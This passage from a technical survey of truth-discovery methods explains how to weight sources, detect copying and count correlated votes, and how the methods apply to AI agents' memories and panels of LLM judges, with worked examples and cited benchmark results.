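The similarity term is an awkward way to handle prices and times, for which an answer can be nearly right. Li, Li and colleagues, in *Resolving Conflicts in Heterogeneous Data by Truth Discovery and Source Reliability Estimation*, instead measure every error as a distance. Their method, CRH, looks for the answers and source weights that make the total weighted distance between answers and claims as small as possible:

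minimise Σₖ *w*ₖ Σᵢ *d*(*v*ᵢ\*, *v*ᵢₖ), subject to Σₖ exp(−*w*ₖ) = 1.

Here *v*ᵢ\* is the estimated answer to item *i*, *v*ᵢₖ is source *k*'s claim about it, and *w*ₖ is that source's weight. For categories, the distance *d* is 0 if the claim matches the estimated answer and 1 if it doesn't. For numbers, *d* is the gap between them, divided by the standard deviation of the claims about that item so that heights and prices are comparable. Without the constraint, the method could lower the total without limit by making the weights negative.

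Like expectation-maximisation, CRH alternates between two easy problems. With the answers fixed, the best weight for a source depends on its total distance *D*ₖ from them:

*w*ₖ = −log( *D*ₖ / Σⱼ *D*ⱼ ).

With the weights fixed, the best answer for a category is the weighted vote,

*v*ᵢ\* = the value *v* with the largest Σₖ *w*ₖ·1(*v*ᵢₖ = *v*),

where 1(·) is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a number, the best answer is the weighted mean,

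*v*ᵢ\* = Σₖ *w*ₖ*v*ᵢₖ / Σₖ *w*ₖ,

if the distance squares the gap, and the weighted median if it does not. The experiments use the median, because one wild claim can't drag it far. They also divide *D*ₖ by the largest total instead of the sum, which takes the worst source's weight down to about zero.

In an example from the paper, three databases give the city and height of five people. They list Joe's city as Washington, New York and New York, and Bob's height as 1.72, 1.70 and 1.90 metres. Voting gives New York and averaging gives 1.77, and both are wrong. The cities alone hardly distinguish the first database from the third, but the third's heights are far from those in the other two. After three rounds, the databases' weights are 0.67, 0.41 and 0.01. The first outweighs the other two combined, so the estimates change to the true values, Washington for Joe's city and 1.72 metres for Bob's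 height.

CRH got the city right because of evidence about heights. This only works if a source that is careless about one is also careless about the other, which isn't true of the colleague who is good on dates but bad on prices. The logarithm also lets a source whose claims are very close to the current estimates get an enormous weight, which an adversary can exploit to poison the results.

### Sources with many claims and sources with few

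Methods also differ in how much a source gains from making many claims. Jeff Pasternack and Dan Roth compared several rules in *Knowing What to Believe* (2010). The simplest, Sums, adapts an algorithm for ranking web pages by their links. The belief in a value is the sum of its sources' trust, and a source's trust is the sum of the beliefs in its values. The method rescales both after each round so that they don't grow forever. If two sites have the same average belief in their values, one with 1,000 claims gets 100 times the trust of one with 10. A variant called Average-Log multiplies the average belief by the logarithm of the number of claims, which cuts that ratio to three.

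Investment, another of their rules, divides a source's trust equally among its claims, so a source that makes many claims invests little in each. The belief in a value is the total invested in it raised to the power 1.2, and this belief is returned to the value's sources as trust, in proportion to what each invested. Suppose two sources each invest 1 in 12 May and a third invests 1 in 13 May. The beliefs are 2.30 and 1, so the first two sources get back 1.15 each and the third gets back 1. Repeated rounds compound the advantage of agreeing with others. PooledInvestment rescales the beliefs so that their sum for each item equals the total invested in that item. With the same power, the returns are 1.05, 1.05 and 0.91, so the third source now loses trust. Pasternack and Roth also let a user add common-sense constraints, such as that a city's population grows over time, which can exclude a value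 however many sources support it.

CRH has the opposite problem from Sums. When sources differ greatly in how much they claim, it uses each source's average distance, so a source with two lucky claims can outrank one with a long and nearly perfect record. Much the same group addressed this in Li, Li and colleagues, in *A Confidence-Aware Approach for Truth Discovery on Long-Tail Data*, where "long-tail" means that most sources make very few claims. Their method, CATD, assumes that a source's errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and an unknown variance. It calculates a 95% confidence interval for that variance and uses the upper end, the worst case that is still plausible. The weight is the inverse of this upper end:

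*w*ₛ ∝ *c*(*n*ₛ) / Σᵢ (*x*ᵢₛ − *x*ᵢ\*)².

The sum is of the source's squared errors against the current answers. The factor *c*(*n*) is the 2.5th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with *n* degrees of freedom, where *n* is the number of claims. With no allowance for uncertainty in the observed errors, *c*(*n*) would equal *n*. It is about 81% of *n* for 200 claims, 32% for 10 claims, and 2.5% for 2 claims.

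The paper illustrates this with four sources. Two of them each have an average squared error of 0.1, but one made 200 claims and the other made 2. Weights based on error alone would be 0.48 for both, whereas CATD gives 0.94 to the source with 200 claims and 0.03 to the source with 2. The latter gets about the same weight as a source with 200 claims and an average squared error of 3.

Dropping small sources altogether, though simpler, worked badly on a set of city populations from Wikipedia's edit histories. Removing every editor with less than 1% as many claims as the busiest one discarded a fifth of the claims, left 12% of the items with no claims, and made the remaining answers less accurate.

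On the full set, where 4,107 editors had made little more than one claim per item on average, CATD got 14.2% of the checked items wrong. The next-best method, 3-Estimates, which also models how hard each item is, got 15.7% wrong, and majority voting got 52.6% wrong. For hallway lengths measured by phone users, the errors were 12.4% for CATD, 17.8% for CRH and 30.2% for voting. On biographical facts, with an average of 138 claims per item, CATD's error of 3.61% was hardly better than voting's 3.66%. The weights therefore helped much more where each item had few claims.

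### Items with several true answers

CRH and CATD look for one true answer per item, but a film has many cast members, and a source that lists only the star has asserted nothing false. The Latent Truth Model of Zhao and colleagues separates omissions from false assertions. It turns each candidate answer into its own yes/no item, such as whether Rupert Grint was in a Harry Potter film. A source that names Grint counts as a yes, one that names other cast members but not Grint counts as a no, and one that doesn't cover the film makes no claim.

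Each source has a *sensitivity*, the probability that it says yes to a true candidate, and a *false positive rate*, the probability that it says yes to a false one. This is the Dawid-Skene model with a two-by-two confusion matrix, which works on web data now that the only answers are yes and no. The paper's example involves IMDB, Netflix and an invented site, BadSource.com. Suppose their error rates are as follows:

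| Source | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Rupert Grint | Johnny Depp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.90 | 0.05 | yes | no |
| Netflix | 0.35 | 0.01 | no | no |
| BadSource.com | 0.60 | 0.40 | no | yes |

Each actor has one yes and two noes, so no voting threshold can accept Grint and reject Depp, but the model can. IMDB's yes multiplies the odds for Grint by 18 (0.90/0.05). Netflix's no multiplies them by only 0.66 (0.65/0.99), because Netflix leaves out most of the cast, and BadSource.com's no multiplies them by 0.67. With even prior odds, Grint's probability is 0.89. The same calculation for Depp gives 0.09, mainly because IMDB rarely omits anyone.

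To estimate the rates and truths together, the method starts with random truth values. It then redraws the truth of each item in turn, with a probability that depends on how often the item's sources are right about all the other items, assuming the current truth values for those items. Averaging over many rounds gives the final probabilities. Zhao and colleagues rule out the mirror solution with a strong prior assumption that false assertions are rare. For the book data, this prior works as if each source had already been checked on 1,010 false candidates and had asserted only 10 of them.

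On 100 books with known authors, the model classified 99.5% of the candidates correctly, compared with 88.0% for voting. Voting missed many second and third authors because booksellers often list only the first. On 100 films chosen from data in which sources disagreed about the director, the model was 89.2% accurate and voting was 82.1% accurate. Investment and TruthFinder labeled every candidate true on both sets, while PooledInvestment labeled nearly all of them false.

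These tests accept a candidate if its score is at least one half, and that threshold explains most of the gap between voting and the Latent Truth Model on the books. Voting did as well as the model when it accepted any author named by about a fifth of the shops. Someone without known answers couldn't find that lower threshold, so the model has a real advantage, but it comes more from calibration than from telling good booksellers from bad ones. On the films, the model stayed ahead of voting over most of the range of thresholds.

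### How often weighting beats a plain vote

Most of these results come from the inventors of the winning method. Li, Dong and colleagues (2015), in *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, ran a broader comparison of fifteen methods against majority voting. They collected 16 attributes of 1,000 stocks from 55 sites every weekday in July 2011, and 6 attributes of 1,200 flights from 38 sites daily in December 2011. The reference answers for stocks came from a vote among five well-known financial sites, and those for flights came from the airlines' own sites. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers over the month for voting and six of the methods.

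| Method | Stocks | Flights |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 92.2 | 88.7 |
| Sums | 92.5 | 88.5 |
| Investment | 79.7 | 78.6 |
| PooledInvestment | 87.1 | 97.9 |
| TruthFinder | 93.0 | 81.8 |
| Accu, separate reliability per attribute | 94.1 | 95.6 |
| Accu with copy detection | 88.4 | 98.7 |

On the stock data, eight of the fifteen methods beat voting, the best by 1.9 percentage points. On the flight data, only six beat voting, but the best did so by 10 points. That method did worse than voting on the stock data, where its copy detector wrongly treated nearly identical numbers as shared errors. Only two methods beat voting on both datasets. They were close variants of each other, and both estimated a site's reliability separately for each attribute, such as departure time or gate.

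The weak point was how the methods estimated trust. On one day's flight data, TruthFinder got 79.3% right, while voting got 86.4%. When the researchers supplied each site's measured accuracy, the same formula got 95.7% right, and all fifteen methods beat voting. Without those figures, several methods had given high trust to groups of poor sites that copied one another, and low trust to the sites that disagreed with them.

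Adding more sources did not always help either. When Li, Dong and colleagues added sites one by one, starting with those that supplied the most correct values, most methods performed best with the first five sites for stocks and the first nine for flights. For stocks on that day, the best method did no better than the best single site.

The experiments with CRH used the same stock and flight data, along with weather forecasts for 20 American cities. On categorical items, CRH had an error rate of 7.0% on stocks (8.2% for voting), 8.2% on flights (8.6% for voting) and 37.6% on weather (48.4% for voting). The six older truth discovery methods tested beat voting in only 5 of 18 cases, and never on flights. TruthFinder did much worse than voting on stocks, although it had done slightly better than voting in the earlier study. The two groups had prepared the data differently, for instance in which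 attributes they treated as numbers, and this was apparently enough to reverse the order.

In *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014), Dalia Attia Waguih and Laure Berti-Equille similarly found that none of the twelve methods they reimplemented was best across all their tests. They used real data and synthetic data in which they controlled how many items each source covered and how the conflicts were distributed. In a later paper, Ba, Berti-Equille and colleagues wrote that no one method fits all cases, and suggested combining several.

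Even the rankings within one data set may be less reliable than they appear, because testers usually know the truth for only a small sample of items. *From Appearance to Essence* (2017) varied the size of that sample on synthetic data and found that small samples bias the comparison between methods. The book and film results above are each based on 100 labelled cases.

These methods work better on crowdsourced data, since workers don't usually copy each other. Zheng, Li and colleagues compared 17 methods on five such data sets in *Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing* (2017). When workers judged whether two product listings described the same product, majority voting was right about 90% of the time and the Dawid-Skene model about 94%. But again, no method was best on every data set. On the one set with numerical answers, where workers scored the emotion in short texts, the plain mean of the scores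 was more accurate than all the methods that weighted the workers.

### Which features matter for an agent

Because a plain vote is often nearly as good, an agent should depart from it only for sources with a substantial record. An agent's memory, with its many rarely seen sources, probably resembles the city-population data. CATD's discount for short records is therefore the most useful of the changes described above, but it is only relative. If every source has made two claims, the factor *c*(*n*) is the same for all of them and cancels out, so the weights are as erratic as they would be without it. An agent in its first weeks would be in this position. It would do better to pull every estimate toward a common value, as the added counts and the hierarchical model do, until some sources have longer records.

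Handling mixed data types matters almost as much. A calendar tool that is five minutes off is still a good source, but a method that treats every mismatch as an error would penalize it as much as one that has the wrong day. CRH divides the distance between values by the standard deviation of the item's claims, which solves this when an item has many claims but not when it has two. The standard deviation of two numbers is proportional to the gap between them, so a five-minute disagreement counts as much as a five-hour one. An agent should instead fix the scale in advance for each kind of item. Li, Dong and colleagues similarly treated times within ten minutes of each other as equal.

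Items with several true answers, such as who is coming to a meeting, need the Latent Truth Model's distinction between omissions and false assertions. However, the agent should not treat every omission as a denial. A film database's cast list is meant to be complete, whereas a colleague who writes "Anna and Luis are coming" may not be naming everyone. Treating that email as a denial that anyone else will attend would lower the colleague's estimated sensitivity without good reason and count as evidence against every other guest. It is safer to record a denial only when the source claims to give the whole list.

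Like Bonald and Combes's method, the model can process claims as they arrive. It stores each source's expected counts of true and false answers and uses them to judge new claims. In Zhao and colleagues' film test, a version that learned the sources' error rates from the other films and applied them to the 100 labelled ones scored 89.7%, as good as fitting everything at once. This approach assumes that the sources stay about as reliable as before, and that the agent has extracted the claims correctly and noticed which facts have changed.

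## What happens when sources copy each other or share a base model?

Truth discovery treats agreement as evidence of accuracy, so it can overestimate the reliability of sources that make the same errors. Such sources form a *correlated group*. They may copy each other, have the same owner, or, if they are AI agents, run on the same base model.

Suppose five sources answer yes/no items. Two of them work independently, and each is right 90% of the time. The other three all copy one web page that is right 60% of the time. The three copies always form a majority, so a majority vote is also right 60% of the time.

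Estimating reliability doesn't fix this. If the majority answers count as the truth, the three copies appear correct on every item. The two good sources match the page on only 58% of items, so they look little better than chance. The next weighted vote therefore follows the page again, and further rounds change nothing. A method given the true reliabilities would be right on 91.8% of items if it counted the page only once.

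The Dawid-Skene model assumes that sources' errors are independent given the truth, but sources that copy each other or share a base model make correlated errors. Adding more items would not correct the resulting bias in the model's estimates.

### Detecting copiers from shared errors

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), proposed a way to detect copying from the sources' claims alone. A shared false value is much stronger evidence of copying than a shared true one, because an item usually has one true answer and many possible false ones. Two careful sources will independently agree on many true answers, but they will seldom make the same mistake.

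In their example, five sources list the employers of five computer scientists. Source A gets all five employers right. D and E copy from C, and E introduces an error of its own.

| Source | Stonebraker | DeWitt | Bernstein | Carey | Halevy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | MIT | MSR | MSR | UCI | Google |
| B | Berkeley | MSR | MSR | AT&T | Google |
| C | MIT | UWisc | MSR | BEA | UW |
| D | MIT | UWisc | MSR | BEA | UW |
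| E | MS | UWisc | MSR | BEA | UW |

A majority vote gives the wrong values for DeWitt, Carey and Halevy. A and B agree on three values, all true, while C, D and E agree on three false ones.

The test compares how probable the two sources' claims are if one copies the other and if neither does. Let ε be the probability that an independent claim is false, *n* the number of possible false answers to an item, and *c* the probability that a copier copies any given value. Each item then multiplies the odds of copying by one of three factors:

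- (1 − ε + *c*ε) / (1 − ε) if the sources share a true value
- (*cn* + ε − *c*ε) / ε if they share a false value
- 1 − *c* if their values differ

With the settings that Dong and colleagues used for online booksellers (ε = 0.2, *n* = 100, *c* = 0.8), each shared true value multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2, each shared false value by 400, and each difference by 0.2. If the prior probability of copying is 0.2, ten shared true values and no differences raise it to 0.61. If one of the ten shared values is false, the probability rises to 0.998.

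Sharing a false value is such strong evidence of copying because there were 100 wrong answers to choose from. On a multiple-choice question with three wrong options, the factor would be 12 instead of 400. The formula also assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely. If one mistake is common, such as an old address, independent sources will share it and look like copiers.

### Discounting copied votes

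A copier may still check some values or add its own, so Dong and colleagues reduce its vote instead of removing it. They take the sources behind a value one at a time. The first gets a full vote. Each later source *S* gets the probability that it did not copy the value from any source already counted:

*I*(*S*) = ∏ (1 − *c* · *P*(*S*, *S*′)),

where *P*(*S*, *S*′) is the probability that one of the two sources copies the other, and the product covers the sources *S*′ already counted. Suppose three sources give the same value, *c* is 0.8, and each pair has a 0.4 probability of copying. The first source counts as 1, the second as 1 − 0.32 = 0.68, and the third as 0.68² = 0.46. Together they have 2.14 votes. An exact calculation, which has to go through every possible pattern of copying, gives 2.08.

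In the employer example, C, D and E are almost certainly copies, so together they get about 1.24 votes. This discount is enough to correct DeWitt and Halevy. Carey stays wrong because A and B disagree about him and have only one vote each. To correct Carey, the method must also weight each source by its reliability and multiply that weight by *I*(*S*). After eleven rounds, it estimates reliabilities of 0.97, 0.61, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.21. The true figures are 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

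On the bookseller listings from the TruthFinder test, majority voting got 71% of the author lists right. Weighting by reliability alone raised this to 79%, discounting copies alone raised it to 83%, and doing both raised it to 87%. Being copied often did not indicate quality, since a vote among only the ten most-copied shops was right for 58% of the books. But copy detection can also go wrong, as it did on the stock data in the later comparison by Li, Dong and colleagues.

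### When the copiers are the majority

The copying test uses the current estimate of the truth to decide which shared values are false. If the copiers outnumber everyone else, their shared errors become the estimated truth. Each shared error then multiplies the odds of copying by only 1.2 instead of 400, so the method still counts the copiers' votes.

Dong and colleagues saw this danger, so in the first round, before choosing any answers, their method allows for a shared value being either true or false. In simulations with ten independent sources and nine copiers of one of them, this usually kept accuracy about the same as without the copiers. It failed when independent sources were wrong 90% of the time, because they rarely agreed with each other and the method chose the copied values.

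In *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, Berti-Equille (2026) took real language-model agents' answers to school science questions and added artificial agents that all gave the same wrong answer. Once the added agents were the majority, a method that looked for shared errors was right on about 46% of questions. Grouping agents by their known base model kept accuracy at about 86%, however many she added. When the added agents' common origin was hidden, grouping agents by how often they agreed, whether or not they were right, gave about 72%. Neither kind of grouping uses an estimate of the truth, so the majority's errors can't distort the groups.

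For web pages, similar wording is another clue to copying, and it can be checked without knowing which claims are true. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) compared 200,000 English news articles and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. In a sample of 150 matched pairs, the most common reasons were a shared news-agency story (52 pairs) and shared ownership (40). Another 27 pairs were false matches caused by standard text such as login notices.

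Text comparison needs only one article to detect copying, whereas the test for shared errors needs many items that both sources cover. The text-comparison detector found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that a language model had reworded. A second test, which checks whether a later article names any new people, places or organisations, caught most of the reworded articles.

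Removing copies matters because some models count them as confirmation. When Metales and colleagues showed the small model phi4 one report of a false claim about an invented person, it accepted the claim 21% of the time. With three identical reports from different outlets, it accepted the claim 90% of the time. Adding a note that all three were reprints of one story made no significant difference to phi4, but Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% of the claims without the note and none with it. In a test on about 15,000 real news articles with inserted claims, showing phi4 only one report from each group of copies cut its acceptance of false claims from around 60% to 9%.

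### How many independent votes is a group worth?

Counting a correlated group once is correct only if its members are exact copies. If two reporters rely on the same press officer but each checks some details, the second report adds some evidence. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much evidence correlated reports add in a setting where the right answer is known exactly. Each source issued three reports, each correct 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports were equivalent to 3 independent ones if their errors were uncorrelated, 1.70 at a correlation of 0.3, 1.27 at 0.6, and 1 if they were copies.

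An instruction to count each source once can therefore make a model's estimates worse. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed it in all 744 cases where reports from the same source had independent errors, and their probabilities moved further from the correct ones.

The usual measure of what a group is worth is its *effective number of votes*. To compute it for a panel of models, one needs a set of questions with known answers. For each model, write 1 for every question it gets wrong and 0 for every question it gets right. The correlation between two models' lists shows how far they fail on the same questions. Let ρ be the average correlation over all pairs of the *k* models, and let σ² be the variance of a single vote. The variance of the panel's average vote is then

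σ² (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) / *k*.

An average of *m* independent votes has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number:

*m* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ).

A panel of *k* sources with correlation ρ is worth *k* independent votes if ρ is 0 and one vote if ρ is 1. As *k* grows, the number of independent votes it is worth, *m*, approaches 1/ρ. *Odds Law*, a theoretical paper, gives the example of a thousand voters with a correlation of 0.1, who are worth about ten independent ones.

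*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven companies. The models judged whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it, or did neither, and the reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. Adding equally correlated judges could not raise this above about 2.6.

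The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, about the same as the best single judge (71.8%). With independent errors, it would have been right on about 94%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Some of these items are ambiguous, and people disagreed about them too, but the panel was worth only 2.67 independent votes even on items where at least 80% of people gave the same answer. Dawid-Skene did slightly worse than the majority vote, at 70.7%.

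#### Different companies, similar errors

Choosing models from different companies does not solve the problem. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but so did more accurate models in general.

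Newer models also make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three judges together were worth 1.4 independent votes.

Models can make the same mistakes without copying each other, which weakens the test for copying. On a benchmark of Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A detector that assumes errors are spread evenly across the wrong options would incorrectly flag these models as copying each other. Their agreement is still weaker evidence than it seems, because their errors are correlated.

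#### What the effective number leaves out

The effective number of votes measures redundancy, and a more redundant panel can still be more accurate. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the three frontier models had an effective number of 1.4 votes, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. A mixed panel of eleven strong and weak models had an effective number of 3.8 votes but was right only 91.5% of the time.

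The average correlation also does not show how errors combine across three or more sources. Suppose three sources are each wrong on half the items, and any two of them err independently. The formula gives three effective votes. If either exactly one source or all three are wrong on each item, and the four possible patterns are equally common, the majority is wrong on a quarter of the items. If instead either none or exactly two are wrong, again with the four patterns equally common, the majority is wrong on three quarters.

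In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that 67 models all failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, more than twice the 2.3% expected from their pairwise correlations. That figure rests on only 17 problems, but whenever every source gives a wrong answer, no weighting of their votes can produce the right one.

### Truth discovery with agents that share base models

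Berti-Equille's main experiment tested whether giving less weight to groups of correlated agents could restore truth discovery's accuracy. She used 13 agents built on five base models. Six ran on Llama 3.2 and differed only in their instructions, sampling or retrieval. Four ran on Qwen 2.5, and the other three each had a different base model. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions from many subjects, the Llama agents were the least accurate (43–49%) and the Qwen agents were the most accurate (76–83%).

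Her method starts from the one-parameter Dawid-Skene model and multiplies each agent's vote by a weight. One version uses the known base models:

*w* = 1 / (number of agents on the same base model).

The other uses only the answers:

*w* = 1 / (1 + number of other agents that agree with this one more than a set threshold).

Suppose the six Llama agents answer B, the four Qwen agents and one other answer C, and the remaining two answer A and D. A plain vote gives B, by six to five. Under the first weighting rule, each Llama agent has a sixth of a vote and each Qwen agent a quarter, so C wins by two votes to one. The method's first pass computes this weighted vote, and later passes also estimate the agents' reliabilities.

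The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four benchmarks. SciQ has easy science questions, TruthfulQA has questions that invite popular misconceptions, and ARC has harder school science questions. Only the method in the last row uses the correct answers to choose which sources to believe.

| Method | MMLU | SciQ | TruthfulQA | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 62.4 | 96.9 | 65.0 | 84.7 |
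| Dawid-Skene | 50.0 | 96.9 | 55.1 | 84.0 |
| TruthFinder | 52.5 | 96.9 | 55.4 | 85.8 |
| Accu with copy detection | 53.0 | 96.9 | 56.2 | 85.0 |
| Discount by base model | 71.6 | 97.6 | 58.6 | 87.9 |
| Discount by agreement | 71.6 | 96.9 | 61.5 | 83.2 |
| Best agent, chosen with labels | 82.3 | 97.6 | 80.1 | 90.5 |

On MMLU, Dawid-Skene did much worse than majority voting because it had learned to follow the Llama agents. Its answers matched their most common answer on 98.8% of questions, and that answer was right only 47% of the time. Correlated errors caused this failure, since on simulated agents with independent errors, the same program beat majority voting by 99.2% to 97.8%. The 2009 copy detector also did worse than majority voting on MMLU.

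Discounting raised accuracy on MMLU to 71.6% without any labels. MMLU was the only benchmark where the gain over majority voting was statistically significant, and on TruthfulQA both discounts scored below majority voting. The gain was smaller in a larger test of 10,000 MMLU questions, where discounting by base model scored 70.7% and majority voting scored 67.4%.

Estimating reliability contributed almost nothing to these answers. On MMLU, the first pass alone, a simple weighted vote, scored 71.7%. The later passes did rank the agents much better. Berti-Equille compared the estimated and true rankings with a rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. Dawid-Skene scored −0.62 because it ranked the weak Llama agents highest. The method with discounting by agreement scored 0.94 on the 160 questions and 0.68 on the 10,000. Its ranking would be useful for deciding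 which agents to trust.

### When discounting makes the answers worse

The MMLU result depended on the largest group being the least accurate. To measure this, Berti-Equille ran the method on 713 subsets of the agents for each benchmark. In random subsets where the largest group was not the most accurate, discounting by base model beat majority voting on MMLU 98% of the time, typically by 10 percentage points. Where the largest group was the most accurate, discounting lost 84% of the time, typically by 3 points.

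She then added ten slightly altered copies of the best agent to the full set. Majority voting on MMLU improved from 61.2% to 80.8%, while discounting by base model stayed at 71–72%. The copies contained almost no new evidence, but they gave the best agent more votes, much as a good reliability estimate would have given it more weight. Ideally, a method would count the group about once and give that vote a high weight, which requires evidence that the group is reliable.

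Agreement with sources outside the group should, in principle, reveal this, as in the calculation with three independent sources. Berti-Equille tested one such statistic, the agreement between the largest group's usual answer and everyone else's. She also tested how often discounting changed the majority's answer. Over all 2,852 selections, neither statistic predicted where discounting would help much better than guessing, scoring 0.53 and 0.51 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Another statistic might work, but correlations between different base models make one hard to find, because sources outside the group may share its errors.

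Hossain and colleagues found a similar result with panels of judges. When a batch contained a single pattern of shared errors, a classifier that saw only the votes could identify it 85% of the time. For mixed batches, using the classifier to choose a voting rule was no better, within the margin of error, than always using the same rule.

### What twenty labelled questions can do

A few known answers helped more than any of these corrections. Berti-Equille used 20 labelled questions to find the agent that got the most of them right, then used that agent's answers for all the other questions. On MMLU, ARC and TruthfulQA, this beat every aggregation method she tested. It scored 80.5% on MMLU, compared with 71.1% for discounting by base model, and five labels were enough to beat discounting. On SciQ, where nearly every agent was right, the choice of agent made little difference.

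Accuracy depended on how the labels were used. Setting the agreement threshold with ten labelled questions gave 66.9% on MMLU, worse than the 71.3% from a rule without labels. Fixing the known answers inside the iterative procedure to inform the reliability estimates changed accuracy on the other MMLU questions by at most 0.1 percentage points, because each known answer added only one observation per agent, too little to outweigh all the unlabelled questions. An agent with a few verified items should therefore score its sources directly on those items.

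Two features of the experiment made this easier than it would be with an agent's memory. Berti-Equille put every question to every agent, so the best one almost always had an answer. A memory's best source will often have made no claim about the item, and the agent using the memory must then combine weaker sources. The agents in the experiment also differed widely in accuracy. With 20 labels, the measured accuracy of a source that is right 80% of the time has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. That is usually precise enough to distinguish it from a source that is right half the time, but not from one that is right 75% of the time.

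## What must be added to run these methods on an agent's memory?

Berti-Equille asked every agent the same multiple-choice questions, so her experiments began with a complete table of sources, items and claims. An agent's memory holds emails, chat messages, web pages and the agent's own notes about them. The agent has to turn this text into a table before running any of the methods, and every step of the conversion can introduce errors that the methods will then attribute to the sources.

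### Turning notes into claims

Suppose that on 8 April the colleague writes to the sales manager: "The supplier says we're on for the 13th of next month." A usable entry for this claim might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Date of the next meeting with the supplier |
| Value | 13 May |
| Source | The supplier, as reported by the colleague |
| Channel | Email |
| Time of the claim | 8 April |
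| Original words | "on for the 13th of next month" |
| Derived from | The colleague's email of 8 April |

*From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) describes a system that builds similar records when an agent answers a question. Each record contains a claim, references to the memories that support it, a verbatim quotation and, where it matters, a time. The system flags any quotation that doesn't match the cited text. This catches invented quotations but not real quotations that the model has misread. In the example, the quotation would pass the check even if the model had recorded the date as 13 April.

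Models extract claims fairly accurately when told what to look for. In Yang and colleagues' experiment with 480 simulated people, the values GPT-5.4 extracted from the written records matched the underlying data in 93% of cases. The mismatches lowered the best method's accuracy from 82.3% to 80.3%. But the model had each question and its three or four possible answers in advance. Singh tested a harder version, in which a model had to identify the entity, attribute and value for 30 facts about a software repository. About 97% of the facts could still be recovered. Singh considers the 3% loss a minimum, because the answering model was given every stored belief and could therefore find a fact even if it was filed under the wrong heading.

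Extraction also has to get the source right. If the assistant credits the date to the colleague alone, and the supplier's web page gives the same date, the two will look like independent confirmations even though both came from the supplier.

The assistant must then match the claim to an item. The supplier may appear in the memory under its legal name, a brand name and its sales representative's name, and the supplier may have two meetings planned. If the assistant merges the two meetings into one item, correct claims about each will seem to contradict each other, and the estimated reliability of good sources will fall. If it splits one meeting into two items, it will miss real conflicts and reduce the overlap between sources that the estimates depend on. Singh's system treats two entities as candidates for merging when its beliefs about their shared attributes are similar, which could wrongly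 merge two colleagues with the same employer, office and job title.

Different wordings of the same value cause a similar problem. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) found that a benchmark's text comparison rejected "goalie" when the expected answer was "goaltender". It also accepted "rugby union" for "rugby", although "rugby union" was the outdated answer in that benchmark. A missed match splits the votes for a value, and a false match counts a disagreement as support. An agent can convert dates and numbers to a standard form, but it needs a model to judge whether two free-text answers mean the same thing.

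Each claim also needs at least two timestamps, one for when the source made it and one for when the agent read it. The agent needs the first to interpret a phrase like "next month". If the supplier last edited a web page in March and the agent reads it in October, the page is evidence about March.

#### How finely to divide sources

The last choice is what counts as one source. It could be a website, an author, or only an author's claims about prices. A narrower definition describes a source's behaviour more precisely but leaves fewer claims from which to estimate its reliability.

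Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, faced this problem at Google when scoring web pages by the accuracy of the facts on them. Their programs had extracted fewer than five facts from each of 74% of the pages. So they arranged sources in a hierarchy, with the website at the top, then one kind of fact on that site, then a single page. They merged any source with fewer than five claims into the level above. For example, if a site has two claims each about birth dates, birthplaces and genders, the three sources become one with six claims.

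An agent could group claims by sender, then by kind of item. A colleague who has made only two claims about prices would be judged on their whole record. A stranger who has written once could be grouped with other strangers, but not with the whole inbox.

The best level also depends on how many known facts are available. When Dong and colleagues used none, merging small sources reduced the mean squared error of the estimated truth probabilities from 0.105 to 0.090. When they set the starting reliabilities from Freebase, a public database of facts, merging increased the error from 0.054 to 0.059. Known facts help most when sources are narrow, since there is little other evidence about each one.

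### Separating the source's errors from the reader's

The table can list a false claim for an accurate page because the program that extracted the claim made a mistake. In Google's data, these extraction errors were far more common than errors on the pages. Knowledge-Based Trust estimates the two kinds of error separately.

The paper's example has eight web pages and five extraction programs. Four pages state that Barack Obama's nationality is American, two state that it is Kenyan, and two don't mention it. The programs extract "USA" 12 times and "Kenya" 12 times, so the two values tie under a method that treats each page-program pair as a source.

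The model first asks what each page states. Let *R* be the probability that a program extracts a claim the page makes, and *Q* the probability that it extracts one the page does not make. A program that extracts the claim contributes log(*R*/*Q*), and a program that doesn't contributes log((1 − *R*)/(1 − *Q*)). With the paper's values, the votes are:

| Program | *R* | *Q* | Vote if it extracts the claim | Vote if it does not |
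|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.6 | −4.6 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 3.9 | −0.7 |
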